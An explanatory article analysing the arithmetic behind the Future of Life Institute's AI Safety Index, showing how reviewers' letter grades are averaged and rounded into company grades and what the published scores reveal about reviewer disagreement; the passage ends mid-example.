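# How reviewers' judgments become letter grades for AI companies

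## From a reviewer's letter to a company's grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, a report card on the safety practices of companies that build advanced AI. FLI's staff collect the evidence. Outside experts, most of them professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, then give each company a letter grade in each of six subject areas, and FLI combines those letters into a single grade for the company. News outlets report the grades and the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for instance, reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, and that three companies had failed.

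FLI calls the six subject areas domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms covers its models' results on safety benchmarks and, since July 2026, its record of incidents and its military work. Safety Frameworks covers its published rules for handling severe risks, and Existential Safety covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance & Accountability covers its legal structure and whistleblower protections. Information Sharing covers what it discloses and what it tells lawmakers. Within each domain, FLI gathers evidence on several narrower items called indicators, such as watermarking or bug bounties.

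Four editions appeared between December 2024 and July 2026. The domains stayed roughly the same, while the companies, indicators and reviewers changed.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Highest overall grade | Lowest overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Meta, F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | DeepSeek, F (0.37) |
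| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

### What a reviewer does

According to the method section of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026 and sent its reviewers the grading sheets the same day. For each indicator, the sheets list what FLI found about each company in public documents, news reports and its own survey, which five of the nine companies returned. They also contain a grading scale for each domain, meant to hold companies to an absolute standard instead of ranking them against each other.

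Each reviewer reads the sheet for a domain and gives every company one letter grade for that domain. FLI fixes no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decides how much each one counts. One reviewer might care most about human uplift trials, which measure how far a model helps people do harm. Another might care most about whether outsiders tested the model before release. These two reviewers could agree on every fact in the sheet and still give different grades. Reviewers' emphasis differed in a similar way in the July 2026 comments on Risk Assessment, where two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of risks it covered and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and autonomous research.

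The Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves the weights open so that experts can stress what they consider critical. But its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) lists among its limitations that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies".

Not every reviewer grades every domain. For its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose one group of reviewers for Existential Safety and another for Current Harms, and invited all reviewers to grade the rest. Some graded only the domains they knew best, but each domain had at least four graders. FLI also lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that did not engage with its survey. It had planned a small bonus for the smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI, but dropped it for simplicity.

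### Letters into points

FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers so that it can average them. It uses the grade-point scale that American schools and colleges use to compute a student's grade point average (GPA). The full scale is below.

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

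The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports give the numerical values of the top four letter grades and of an F, which is 0. The values in between follow the usual American pattern, in which a plus adds 0.3 to the plain letter's value and a minus subtracts 0.3. The web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists only the plain letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

American institutions differ in how they treat an A+. Some count it as 4.3, as FLI does, others count it as 4.0, the same as an A, and some don't award it at all. FLI's choice can have made little difference to the Index so far. The highest domain grade in any edition is an A-, and capping an A+ at 4.0 would change an A- only if one of the reviewers behind it had given an A+.

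Each step on the letter scale, such as C to C+, is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, except the step from F to D-, which is worth 0.7. A reviewer who raises a grade from F to D- therefore moves the average more than twice as far as one who raises a grade from C to C+. This matters because 18 of the 54 domain grades in July 2026 were Fs.

### Two rounds of averaging

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calculates a company's score in each domain by averaging the grade points from all the reviewers who graded it there. It then averages the six domain scores, with equal weight, into an overall score, which it publishes to two decimals and as a letter. The July 2025 web page of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes the overall grade as the "unweighted average across all six domains".

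Anyone can repeat the second round of averaging for December 2024, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed every domain score in that edition. Anthropic had 2.67 in Risk Assessment, 2.83 in Current Harms, 1.67 in Safety Frameworks, 1.57 in Existential Safety, 2.42 in governance and 1.63 in transparency. The average is 2.13, which matches the published score and which FLI reported as a C. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. For Zhipu AI and Meta it gives about 1.13 and 0.67, while FLI printed 1.11 and 0.65, although the letter grades would be the same either way. Rounding in the domain scores could shift the result by at most 0.005, so these differences must have another cause, which FLI does not explain.

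Weighting the domains equally can still give their indicators unequal weights. In July 2026, Existential Safety had four indicators and Information Sharing had ten. If a reviewer weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each existential-safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score that reviewer had in mind for a company, and each information-sharing indicator would make up 1/60.

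A reviewer's influence also depends on how many colleagues graded the same domain. With four graders, one letter counts for a quarter of the domain score and a twenty-fourth of the overall score. Raising that letter from C to C+ adds 0.075 to the domain score and about 0.01 to the overall score. The effect is smaller with seven graders.

### Two panels, one average

Suppose that two panels of four reviewers each grade a company in the same domain. The close panel gives C, C, C and C+. The split panel gives B-, C+, C and D+. In grade points:

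- close panel: (2.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 2.3) / 4 = 2.075
- split panel: (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.3) / 4 = 2.075

Both averages are just above the value of a C and well below that of a C+, so both companies get a C however scores are converted to letters. But reviewers on the close panel nearly agreed, while the highest and lowest grades on the split panel were four steps apart.

The usual measure of such disagreement is the standard deviation. It is computed by squaring each grade's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing the sum by one less than the number of grades, and taking the square root. On the close panel, three grades lie 0.075 below the average and one lies 0.225 above it, giving a standard deviation of 0.15. On the split panel, two grades lie 0.625 and 0.225 above the average and two lie 0.075 and 0.775 below it, giving 0.59. A typical reviewer is roughly half a step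 from the average on the close panel and two steps on the split panel. When all the grades are for the same company in the same domain, as here, their standard deviation is called the reviewer spread.

Four reviewers can differ a good deal while their average stays fairly steady, because harsh and kind grades partly cancel. The standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if other, equally qualified reviewers had done the grading. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reviewers. With four reviewers, that means dividing by two, which gives about 0.08 for the close panel and 0.30 for the split one. The uncertainty in the C grade is therefore about a quarter of a step for the close panel and a whole step for the split one.

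FLI offers the grades as an assessment of the companies, not as a poll of seven named experts. One could read a grade as simply what those experts think, with nothing to estimate, because FLI picked them rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. That reading is coherent but narrow. The panel also changes between editions. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition for lack of time, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh missed the second because of a family emergency. Six of the eight reviewers for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) served again in July 2026, joined by one newcomer.

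One reviewer's absence can change a company's grade. If the reviewer who gave the D+ drops out of the split panel, the average of the other three is 2.33, and the company gets a C+. If the reviewer who gave the B- drops out instead, the average falls to 1.87, below the value of a C. On the close panel, the average stays between 2.0 and 2.1 no matter who drops out.

Part of the spread may come from reviewer severity, which is a reviewer's habit of grading all companies higher or lower than colleagues do. Perhaps the reviewer behind the D+ would have placed every company two steps below where the others placed it. The spread would then look alarming, but companies could still be compared with each other, because the strict reviewer would have lowered all their grades by about the same amount. Comparisons over time would be less reliable, because if a strict reviewer leaves between two editions,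 every company that reviewer used to grade will appear to have improved a little. A reader who had the individual grades could separate severity from disagreement about a particular company by checking whether the same person always gave the low grade.

When FLI converts letters to grade points and averages them, it also treats the letters as an interval scale, on which equal numerical distances stand for equal differences, as they do with degrees Celsius. Letters on their own are ordinal, meaning that they only rank things. A B- is better than a C+, but the letters don't show by how much. The grade points assign a size to each step, and in FLI's table a rise from D+ to C- counts for slightly more than a rise from C to C+.

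 The climb from D- to D likewise counts for exactly as much as the climb from A- to A.

The tie between the two panels depends on that assumption. If a college set the B- at 2.8 instead of 2.7, the order of the letters would not change, but the split panel's average would rise to 2.1 and its company would pull ahead. If the college instead set the D+ at 1.2 rather than 1.3, that company would fall behind. A summary based only on the order of the grades, such as the median (the middle grade), would not show a tie. The median is C for the close panel and between C and C+ for the split panel.

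### What FLI publishes

Readers of the Index cannot run any of these checks because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps the individual grades confidential. FLI explains on its July 2025 web page that it does this "to ensure candid assessment". This is a fair reason, since several reviewers work in a small field where the companies they grade also fund research and hire graduates. A reviewer may hesitate to give an F if they expect to see it quoted next to their name.

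FLI could keep the reviewers' names confidential and still publish the standard deviation of their grades, or just the highest and lowest letter, although with only four graders an insider might sometimes guess who gave what. None of the four scorecards includes such a figure, and neither do the method sections of the July 2025 and July 2026 reports. The July 2026 scorecard gives letters for each domain but no scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment there, while FLI writes in its key findings that OpenAI leads the domain. Readers cannot tell how large the lead is or whether the reviewers agreed on it.

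## The July 2026 grades: which letter a score receives

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) prints each company's overall score next to its overall letter. FLI does not explain in its method section how it turns a score into a letter, but the nine pairs for July 2026 are enough to work this out. In the table, the scores and published letters come from FLI's scorecard, and the last two columns are derived from the grade-point scale.

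| Company | Score | Published letter | Points short of the next letter | Letter with the nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | D- |
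| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 | F |

Z.ai is the Chinese company that FLI graded as Zhipu AI in 2024. The French company Mistral entered the Index with this edition. These were still the latest grades on December 2, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page listed the summer edition as the current one.

### Two ways to round

Anthropic's average of 2.66 falls between a C+ (2.3) and a B- (2.7), so FLI needs a rule for choosing a letter. A lower-bound rule gives a company the highest letter whose value its score has reached, which would be a C+ for Anthropic. A nearest-value rule gives the letter whose value is closest to the score, which would be a B-, since 2.66 is 0.04 from 2.7 and 0.36 from 2.3.

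FLI uses the lower-bound rule. All 30 overall letters in the four editions fit it. In the two latest editions, nine of the 17 letters would be higher under the nearest-value rule. The older editions also have clear cases, such as Anthropic's C+ for 2.64 in July 2025 and Meta's F for 0.65 in December 2024.

Some scores narrow the cutoffs to a small range. OpenAI got a C+ for 2.31 in December 2025 and a C for 2.28 in July 2026, so the cutoff for a C+ must be between those scores. In December, DeepSeek got a D for 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98, so the cutoff for a D is between 0.98 and 1.02. If each score received the letter with the nearest value, the cutoffs would be 2.15 for a C+ and 0.85 for a D.

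FLI's wording supports the same reading. In the one-page summary of the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the note under the grades refers to "the US GPA system for grade boundaries". If 2.7 is the lower boundary of a B-, a score of 2.66 is too low for that grade.

The July 2026 domain scores are missing, but the domain letters must follow the same lower-bound rule. Z.ai received three Fs, a D-, a D and a C-. Under the nearest-value rule, an F could stand for at most 0.35, a D- for 0.85, a D for 1.15 and a C- for 1.85. Those maximums add up to 4.90, for an average of 0.82. Z.ai's published score is 0.88, so at least one domain score must be higher than the nearest-value rule allows. The lower-bound rule allows an average of up to 1.07, which is consistent with Z.ai's score. Meta's letters are also incompatible with the nearest-value rule, which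 would allow an average of at most 1.26, while Meta scored 1.32.

### Six companies would move up

If FLI rounded each score to the nearest letter's value, six of the nine companies would rise one step in July 2026. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Google DeepMind and Meta would keep their letters, because their scores are barely above the values of a C and a D+. Mistral would be the only company still failing, because its score is 0.02 below 0.35, the halfway point between an F and a D-.

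This would change what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can conclude from the grades. FLI writes in its results that no company scored above a C+, and that this underlines how far even the strongest performers are from adequate safety. Anthropic, the leader, scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions. It missed a B- by 0.06 points or less each time, and would have received one under the other rule. The C+ ceiling is therefore due in large part to rounding. FLI's judgment may still be right, since a B- would hardly mean that a company's safety was adequate, and Anthropic's grade for existential safety is a D+.

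A reasonable argument supports the lower-bound rule. If a letter stands for a standard, a company should not get that letter before reaching the standard, just as a candidate who needs 70 points to pass an exam does not pass with 69. FLI does ask its reviewers to grade against absolute standards.

FLI uses the same scale in two ways. It counts a reviewer's C+ as exactly 2.3, but it gives a company a C+ for any score from 2.3 up to just under 2.7. As a result, the published letters are lower than the scores they summarize. The nine July letters average 1.00 when converted back to grade points, while the nine scores average 1.27. Giving each score the letter with the nearest value would produce an average of 1.30.

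FLI's rule favors the lower letter when a panel is split between two neighboring ones. Suppose that six reviewers give a company a C+ and the seventh gives it a C. The average is 2.26, so the company gets a C, although only one of the seven reviewers chose that letter. A nearest-value rule would give it a C+. Whenever all the reviewers choose between the same two adjacent letters, a single vote for the lower one is enough to give the company that grade. After such a vote, the company can get the higher letter only if another reviewer grades above it.

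### The wide F

An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. The GPA scale has no other letter in that range, perhaps because colleges have little need to tell one failed course from another.

In the Index, two companies with the same letter can be further apart in score than two with different letters. xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) both get an F, although the 0.32 gap between them is wider than the gap between a C and a C+. Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is only 0.22 above xAI's score, but the D- cutoff falls between them, so readers see one company that passed and one that failed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are 0.27 apart, and both get a C.

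An F from FLI can mean that nearly all reviewers gave the company a little credit, or that most gave it none. If six of seven reviewers give a company a D- and one gives it an F, the average is 0.60 and the company fails. If three give it a D- and four give it an F, the average is 0.30 and the company also fails. Only a score of exactly 0 would mean that every reviewer gave it an F, and no company has had an overall score that low.

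The Fs for individual domains also do not all stand for the same number, and certainly not all for 0. Z.ai's overall score is high enough, given its other letters, that its three Fs must average more than 0.3. Mistral has five Fs and a D-, and the same kind of arithmetic puts the average of its Fs slightly lower, between about 0.2 and 0.26.

### How OpenAI lost its plus

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025, with a score of 2.31, to a C in July 2026, with a score of 2.28. The drop was only 0.03 points, about a tenth of a step, but the two scores are on either side of 2.3. The Future of Life Institute's July scorecard prints each company's previous letter, with an arrow if the letter changed. Comparison with the December scores shows that the arrows depend little on how much the score changed.

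| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | FLI's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | -0.01 | none |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | -0.03 | down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | -0.07 | none |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D- | 0.87, D- | -0.11 | none |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | +0.22 | up |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D- | -0.24 | down |
| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | -0.52 | down |
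| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | -0.55 | down |

OpenAI and DeepSeek got the same arrow, although DeepSeek lost 18 times as many points. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as many points as OpenAI, and Alibaba Cloud lost almost four times as many, but neither got an arrow.

Slightly higher grades from reviewers would have kept OpenAI at a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded it in all six domains, raising one of the 42 grades from C to C+ would have added 0.007 to its overall score, and three such raises would have been about enough. In a domain graded by fewer reviewers, each raise would have added more.

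Even without reviewer error, a score might drift by 0.03 because the panel had lost two reviewers and gained one, and FLI had widened Current Harms to include incidents and military work. OpenAI's domain grades do not suggest a general decline either. They fell in three domains, from B to C+ in Risk Assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in Information Sharing. They rose from C- to C in Current Harms and from D to D+ in Existential Safety, and the grade for its safety framework stayed at C+.

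Anthropic's domain letters moved even more, although its overall score hardly changed and its overall letter stayed at C+. All six domain letters differ from December's. Four rose one step, Information Sharing fell one step, and Risk Assessment fell two, from B to C+.

Rounding to the nearest grade value would have removed OpenAI's arrow, because 2.31 and 2.28 are both closest to a C+, and it would have removed Z.ai's as well. But it would only have moved the cutoffs to the halfway points, and other scores would then be close to a cutoff. Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 would be 0.02 above the cutoff for a D, and Mistral's 0.33 would be 0.02 below the cutoff for a D-. Any rule that turns a continuous score into a few letters will sometimes make a trivial change look like a real one, and readers can only notice this by looking at the score.

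### Slips in FLI's own text

In the results chapter of its July report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives OpenAI's grade as "C+, 2.28", but the scorecard just below gives the same score a C, which is the letter that fits the rule. Rounding to the nearest value can't explain the C+, because the sentence that gives OpenAI's grade also gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66. FLI has not explained the discrepancy, but most likely someone carried the C+ over from the December edition.

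A second slip concerns Existential Safety, the domain with the lowest grades. FLI writes that no company exceeds a C- there, which is true but misleading, because no company reached a C- either. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. FLI repeats the claim in its two-page summary and on the web page. In July 2025, FLI reported that no company had scored above a D in this domain, so someone who compared the two statements might think that the best grade had risen by two steps in a year, when it had risen by one.

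The third discrepancy is in the scale, which has pluses and minuses in the PDF but only five plain letters on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July web page. The web page's note on the scale is presumably shorthand, since FLI printed the same note below the December 2025 scorecard, which has many pluses and minuses. If the note were taken literally, with cutoffs only at 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the July edition would have three Cs, one D and five Fs, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would fail too.

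Readers also can't use the letters to check FLI's claim that Anthropic leads five of the six domains. By letter, Anthropic leads only four outright and ties with OpenAI in Existential Safety, where both got a D+. The fifth lead must come from the unpublished domain scores, as must OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment.

None of these slips changes a score, but they show that the letters are easy to get wrong, even for the people who assign them. A reader who finds two versions of a letter should recompute it from the score.

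### What the press made of the letters

At least one of the slips reappeared in news coverage. Two days after the July release, Krishan (2026) wrote in a newsletter piece, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that no company scored above a C- in existential safety. The correct grade was D+, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported a month later.

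eWeek was also unusual in printing scores, at least for the top three companies. It cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use, and that the C+ ceiling is not "a simple ranking of safe and unsafe vendors". Axios reported the letters and the ranks without scores. So its readers learned that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, but not that one was 0.02 below a C+ and the other 0.01 above a C-.

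Companies with the same letter grade look tied when their scores aren't shown. After the December 2025 edition, *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025) ran in the Los Angeles Times under a subheading about two Bay Area companies with the highest marks, a C-plus. The two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were 0.36 points apart. By July the gap had grown to only 0.38, but OpenAI had slipped below 2.3, so its letter grade was one step below Anthropic's.

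Commentators describe an F in stronger terms than the scores justify. The United Nations University's blog called Meta's F in the first edition "rock bottom", but Meta scored 0.65, much closer to a D- than to 0. Krishan wrote of the July 2026 grades that three companies "fail outright" and that xAI and DeepSeek had nearly identical scores. Those two scores were 0.18 apart, not much less than the 0.22 between xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which passed.

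Headlines can also blur the difference between a domain grade and the overall grade. Fortune headlined its article on the December edition (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*) with the claim that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". All three had an F in the Existential Safety domain, but their overall grade on the Index was a D, two steps above an F.

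Many readers probably know the Index as a ranking. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story, called it a "semiannual safety ranking". FLI encourages this reading by including places in its key findings, where Mistral comes "dead last". Ranks have their own weakness, since a company's place depends on how the others did. Meta's score rose by 0.22 from 1.10, but Meta would have risen to fourth even without that gain, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 0.9.

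Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that release their models' weights, since their customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in their own safeguards. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers speak prominently about the dangers of advanced AI. A panel with other priorities might well have given different grades. Either objection, if sound, would apply to the scores as much as to the letters, so changing the rounding rule would not resolve it.

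### Why FLI uses letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants the Index to influence companies, which requires an audience beyond specialists. In its July 2026 summary, FLI writes that competition may reward profit over safety. The Index is meant to counter this by making safety practices "visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In the introduction to the full report, FLI says the format should suit general readers as well as experts.

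Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads FLI, has made the same case since the first edition. In a statement on FLI's page for that edition, he said FLI launched the Index "to give the public a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". A post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes him as saying, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody." IEEE Spectrum covered the release on December 13, 2024 under the headline "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety".

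Comparability is a weak argument for letters, because the scores already allow finer comparisons. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, differ by 0.01 but both get a D-. A stronger argument is that general readers understand letters more easily. Few people know what 1.32 on a safety index means, but anyone who went to an American school knows roughly what to think of a D+. The letter conveys a verdict as well as a position. It also fits in a headline, and a list of nine numerical scores probably wouldn't get the same coverage.

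It is less clear whether the pressure works. Tegmark told Axios that the survey FLI sends to companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that the number of companies taking part shows that they care. Participation did grow after the early editions, and FLI's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called five responses a win for transparency. In July 2026 the number of responses was still five, out of nine companies instead of eight, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

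The companies also have a reason to answer, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. Meta's grade in that domain rose from D- to D+ between the two editions, and xAI's fell from C to D. The survey can't explain all of that, since the reviewers also weighed nine other indicators. Still, we would expect this pattern if answering FLI's questions helps a company's grade. Answering to improve a grade would show that a company cares how it looks in the Index, but not that the Index makes it handle its models more carefully.

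The Future of Life Institute's own findings are discouraging on that second point. In the July edition, it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest grades, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Nobody can observe whether they would have retreated further without the Index, but researchers in finance have measured how companies react to letter ratings.

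If letter grades do put pressure on companies, the lower-bound rule makes that pressure uneven. OpenAI needs 0.02 more points to regain its C+. Google DeepMind could gain 0.28 points and still get a C, but losing 0.02 would drop it to a C-. Mistral could double its score and still get an F.

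## The December 2024 grades: what published averages reveal about disagreement

In the December 2024 Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published each company's score in each domain to two decimals. The individual letter grades behind those scores are confidential. But the grade-point scale has only 13 values and there were at most seven reviewers, so many averages are impossible, and a few can come from only one set of grades.

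| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Transparency | Printed overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 2.42 | 1.63 | 2.13 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.10 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.13 | 1.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
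| xAI | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.65 |

When all the reviewers give a company the same letter, their average equals that letter's value. Only four of the 36 domain scores equal a letter's value: the three zeros and xAI's 1.00 in Current Harms. For each of the other 32, at least two reviewers gave different letters, though the difference could be as small as one C+ among five Cs.

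An average of zero is more informative, because it requires an F from every reviewer. Every reviewer who graded xAI's risk assessment gave it an F, and so did every reviewer who graded Zhipu AI's plans for existential safety. Meta's zero for transparency is less clear, because FLI lowered some scores in that domain after the reviewers had finished.

### Three companies at 0.35

Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI each averaged 0.35 for their safety frameworks, which FLI reported as an F. No letter has a value between 0 and 0.7, so at least one reviewer must have given an F and at least one must have given a higher grade.

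Multiplying the average by the number of reviewers gives the total of their grades, which can help show how many reviewers gave each grade. The Future of Life Institute names seven reviewers for this edition and reports that at least four graded each domain, so the number to multiply by could be four, five, six or seven. All the grade values are multiples of 0.1, so their total must be one too.

| Reviewers | Total needed for 0.35 | Closest possible totals | Resulting averages | Letters that fit |
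|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.4 | 0.35 | two Fs, two D-s |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 0.34 or 0.36 | none |
| 6 | 2.10 | 2.1 | 0.35 | three Fs, three D-s |
| 7 | 2.45 | 2.4 or 2.5 | 0.34 or 0.36 | none |

With four or six reviewers, none of them can have given a grade above a D-. If the total is 2.1 and one reviewer gave a D, the others' grades would have to add up to 1.1, which no combination of letters does. A D+ would leave 0.8, a C- 0.4 and a C 0.1, which are also impossible. The same reasoning works for a total of 1.4. So exactly half of the reviewers gave an F and the other half gave a D-.

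This assumes that a D- is worth 0.7, a value FLI does not state. The score supports that assumption, because if a D- were worth 0.67, as it is at some colleges, an even split would average 0.33 or 0.34. The inference also assumes that reviewers used only the letters on the scale, not something like "F/D-".

Google DeepMind's 0.80 in the same domain helps show whether there were four reviewers or six. No four letter grades total the required 3.2, but six can total 4.8, for instance four D-s and two Ds. If every reviewer in the domain graded every company, there were six reviewers, and they split three to three over Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. But if there were four and one skipped Google DeepMind, the other three could have produced 0.80 with a total of 2.4, and the split over the other companies could still have been even, at two to two.

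The reviewers had little to disagree about except how to apply the grading scale. None of the three companies had published a safety framework, though all had pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write one. FLI's written scale allowed a D for a framework still in development and an F for a company with no plan. Half of the reviewers apparently gave some credit for the pledge, and the other half gave none. xAI had told FLI in its survey response that it was working on a framework, but it scored no higher than the other two companies. The averages don't show whether the same reviewers gave the Fs each time, although the three identical scores make that likely.

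Meta's F, the only failing overall grade in the first edition, depended on this split over a document that did not exist yet. If the half of the panel that gave Meta an F for safety frameworks had given it a D-, its score in that category would have doubled to 0.70. Its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to 0.71, and because FLI gives a company the highest letter its score has reached, Meta would have received a D- overall.

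### One reviewer out of the whole panel

Meta's score of 0.17 for existential safety means that one reviewer gave it a passing grade and all the others failed it. With six reviewers, only one D and five Fs produce that average. With four, one D- and three Fs average 0.175, which fits if FLI rounded down. Five reviewers could have averaged 0.16 or 0.18, but not 0.17. Seven would need a total of 1.2, which no set of letters produces, because a D- leaves 0.5 and a D leaves 0.2, both less than the 0.7 that another D- would add.

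xAI and Zhipu AI also got an F for existential safety. xAI's score there was 0.35 again, so half of its reviewers thought it deserved a D-. Nobody thought so of Zhipu AI. Readers of the scorecard saw three identical Fs, but one company had failed with half of its reviewers, one with all but one, and one with everybody.

FLI's summary of the comments may help explain the kinder grades. FLI faults all three companies for having no plans or technical research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, but reports that some reviewers saw merit in Meta's open-source releases and in xAI's idea of widely shared, truth-seeking AI, because these might keep power from becoming too concentrated.

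### The GRIM test

Researchers who look for errors in published statistics use the same arithmetic. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced it in *The GRIM test* for psychology, where papers often report the average answer to a question on a scale from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the smallest possible gap between two averages. If ten people each answer one question with a whole number, the average can only change in steps of 0.1.

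The worked example has 52 participants and a reported mean of 6.28. Multiplying the two gives 326.56, but the participants' answers must add up to a whole number, and the nearest one is 327. Dividing 327 by 52 gives 6.29, not 6.28, so the reported mean is impossible. The test shows that somebody made a mistake, but it can't recover the correct mean.

Brown and Heathers searched 260 recent articles from three leading journals and found 71 with means they could test. In 36 of these, at least one mean was impossible, and 16 of those had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine, all of which contained at least one reporting error.

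FLI's grade points are in tenths rather than whole numbers, so in the test seven reviewers are equivalent to 70 people answering in whole numbers. An average of seven reviewers' grades can end in 70 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point, and an average of four reviewers' grades can end in 40. The gaps in the letter scale rule out further averages, as they did with the total of 1.2. Averaging letter grades may be a poor method, but the test still works because it depends only on FLI having averaged them.

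GRIM normally requires a known sample size, as *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains. FLI does not give the number of graders per domain, but a reader can assume the averages are correct and use the test to rule out every panel size that could not have produced them.

In each domain, at least one score rules out five reviewers and at least one rules out seven. In Risk Assessment, for example, five reviewers cannot average 2.67 and seven cannot average 1.55. So the seven reviewers did not all grade every company in any domain. Six reviewers could have produced all the scores in every domain. In governance, as in Safety Frameworks, a score of 0.80 rules out four reviewers unless someone skipped a company.

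Four reviewers could have graded each of Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Existential Safety, depending on how FLI rounded the averages. Averages of four grades often end in exactly 5 at the third decimal, such as 0.175. To match the printed scores for Existential Safety, FLI would have had to round Meta's 0.175 down and OpenAI's 0.925 up. Brown and Heathers accept rounding in either direction, because conventions and programs differ. Many programs store decimals in binary, which makes 0.175 slightly too small and 0.925 slightly too large. A program that rounded the stored values would reproduce all seven scores with averages like these in the three domains. FLI picked a smaller group of reviewers for two of the three, so four is a serious possibility there.

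The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 and July 2026 scorecards give numbers only for the overall scores. An overall score summarizes about 36 letter grades, so it moves in steps of less than 0.003 and can take any two-decimal value, which means GRIM can't rule any value out.

### How much spread an average allows

Scores near the bottom of the scale leave little room for hidden disagreement. If six reviewers split evenly between F and D-, the reviewer spread is 0.38 and the standard error of their average is 0.16. For four reviewers, the figures are 0.40 and 0.20. These figures are large for neighboring letters. Six reviewers split evenly between C and C+ would have a spread of only 0.16, because those letters are closer together in grade points.

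Averages in the middle of the scale leave far more room. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 2.10 in Risk Assessment. Suppose that six people graded them. All of these panels average 2.10:

- C, C, C, C, C+, C+, with a spread of 0.15
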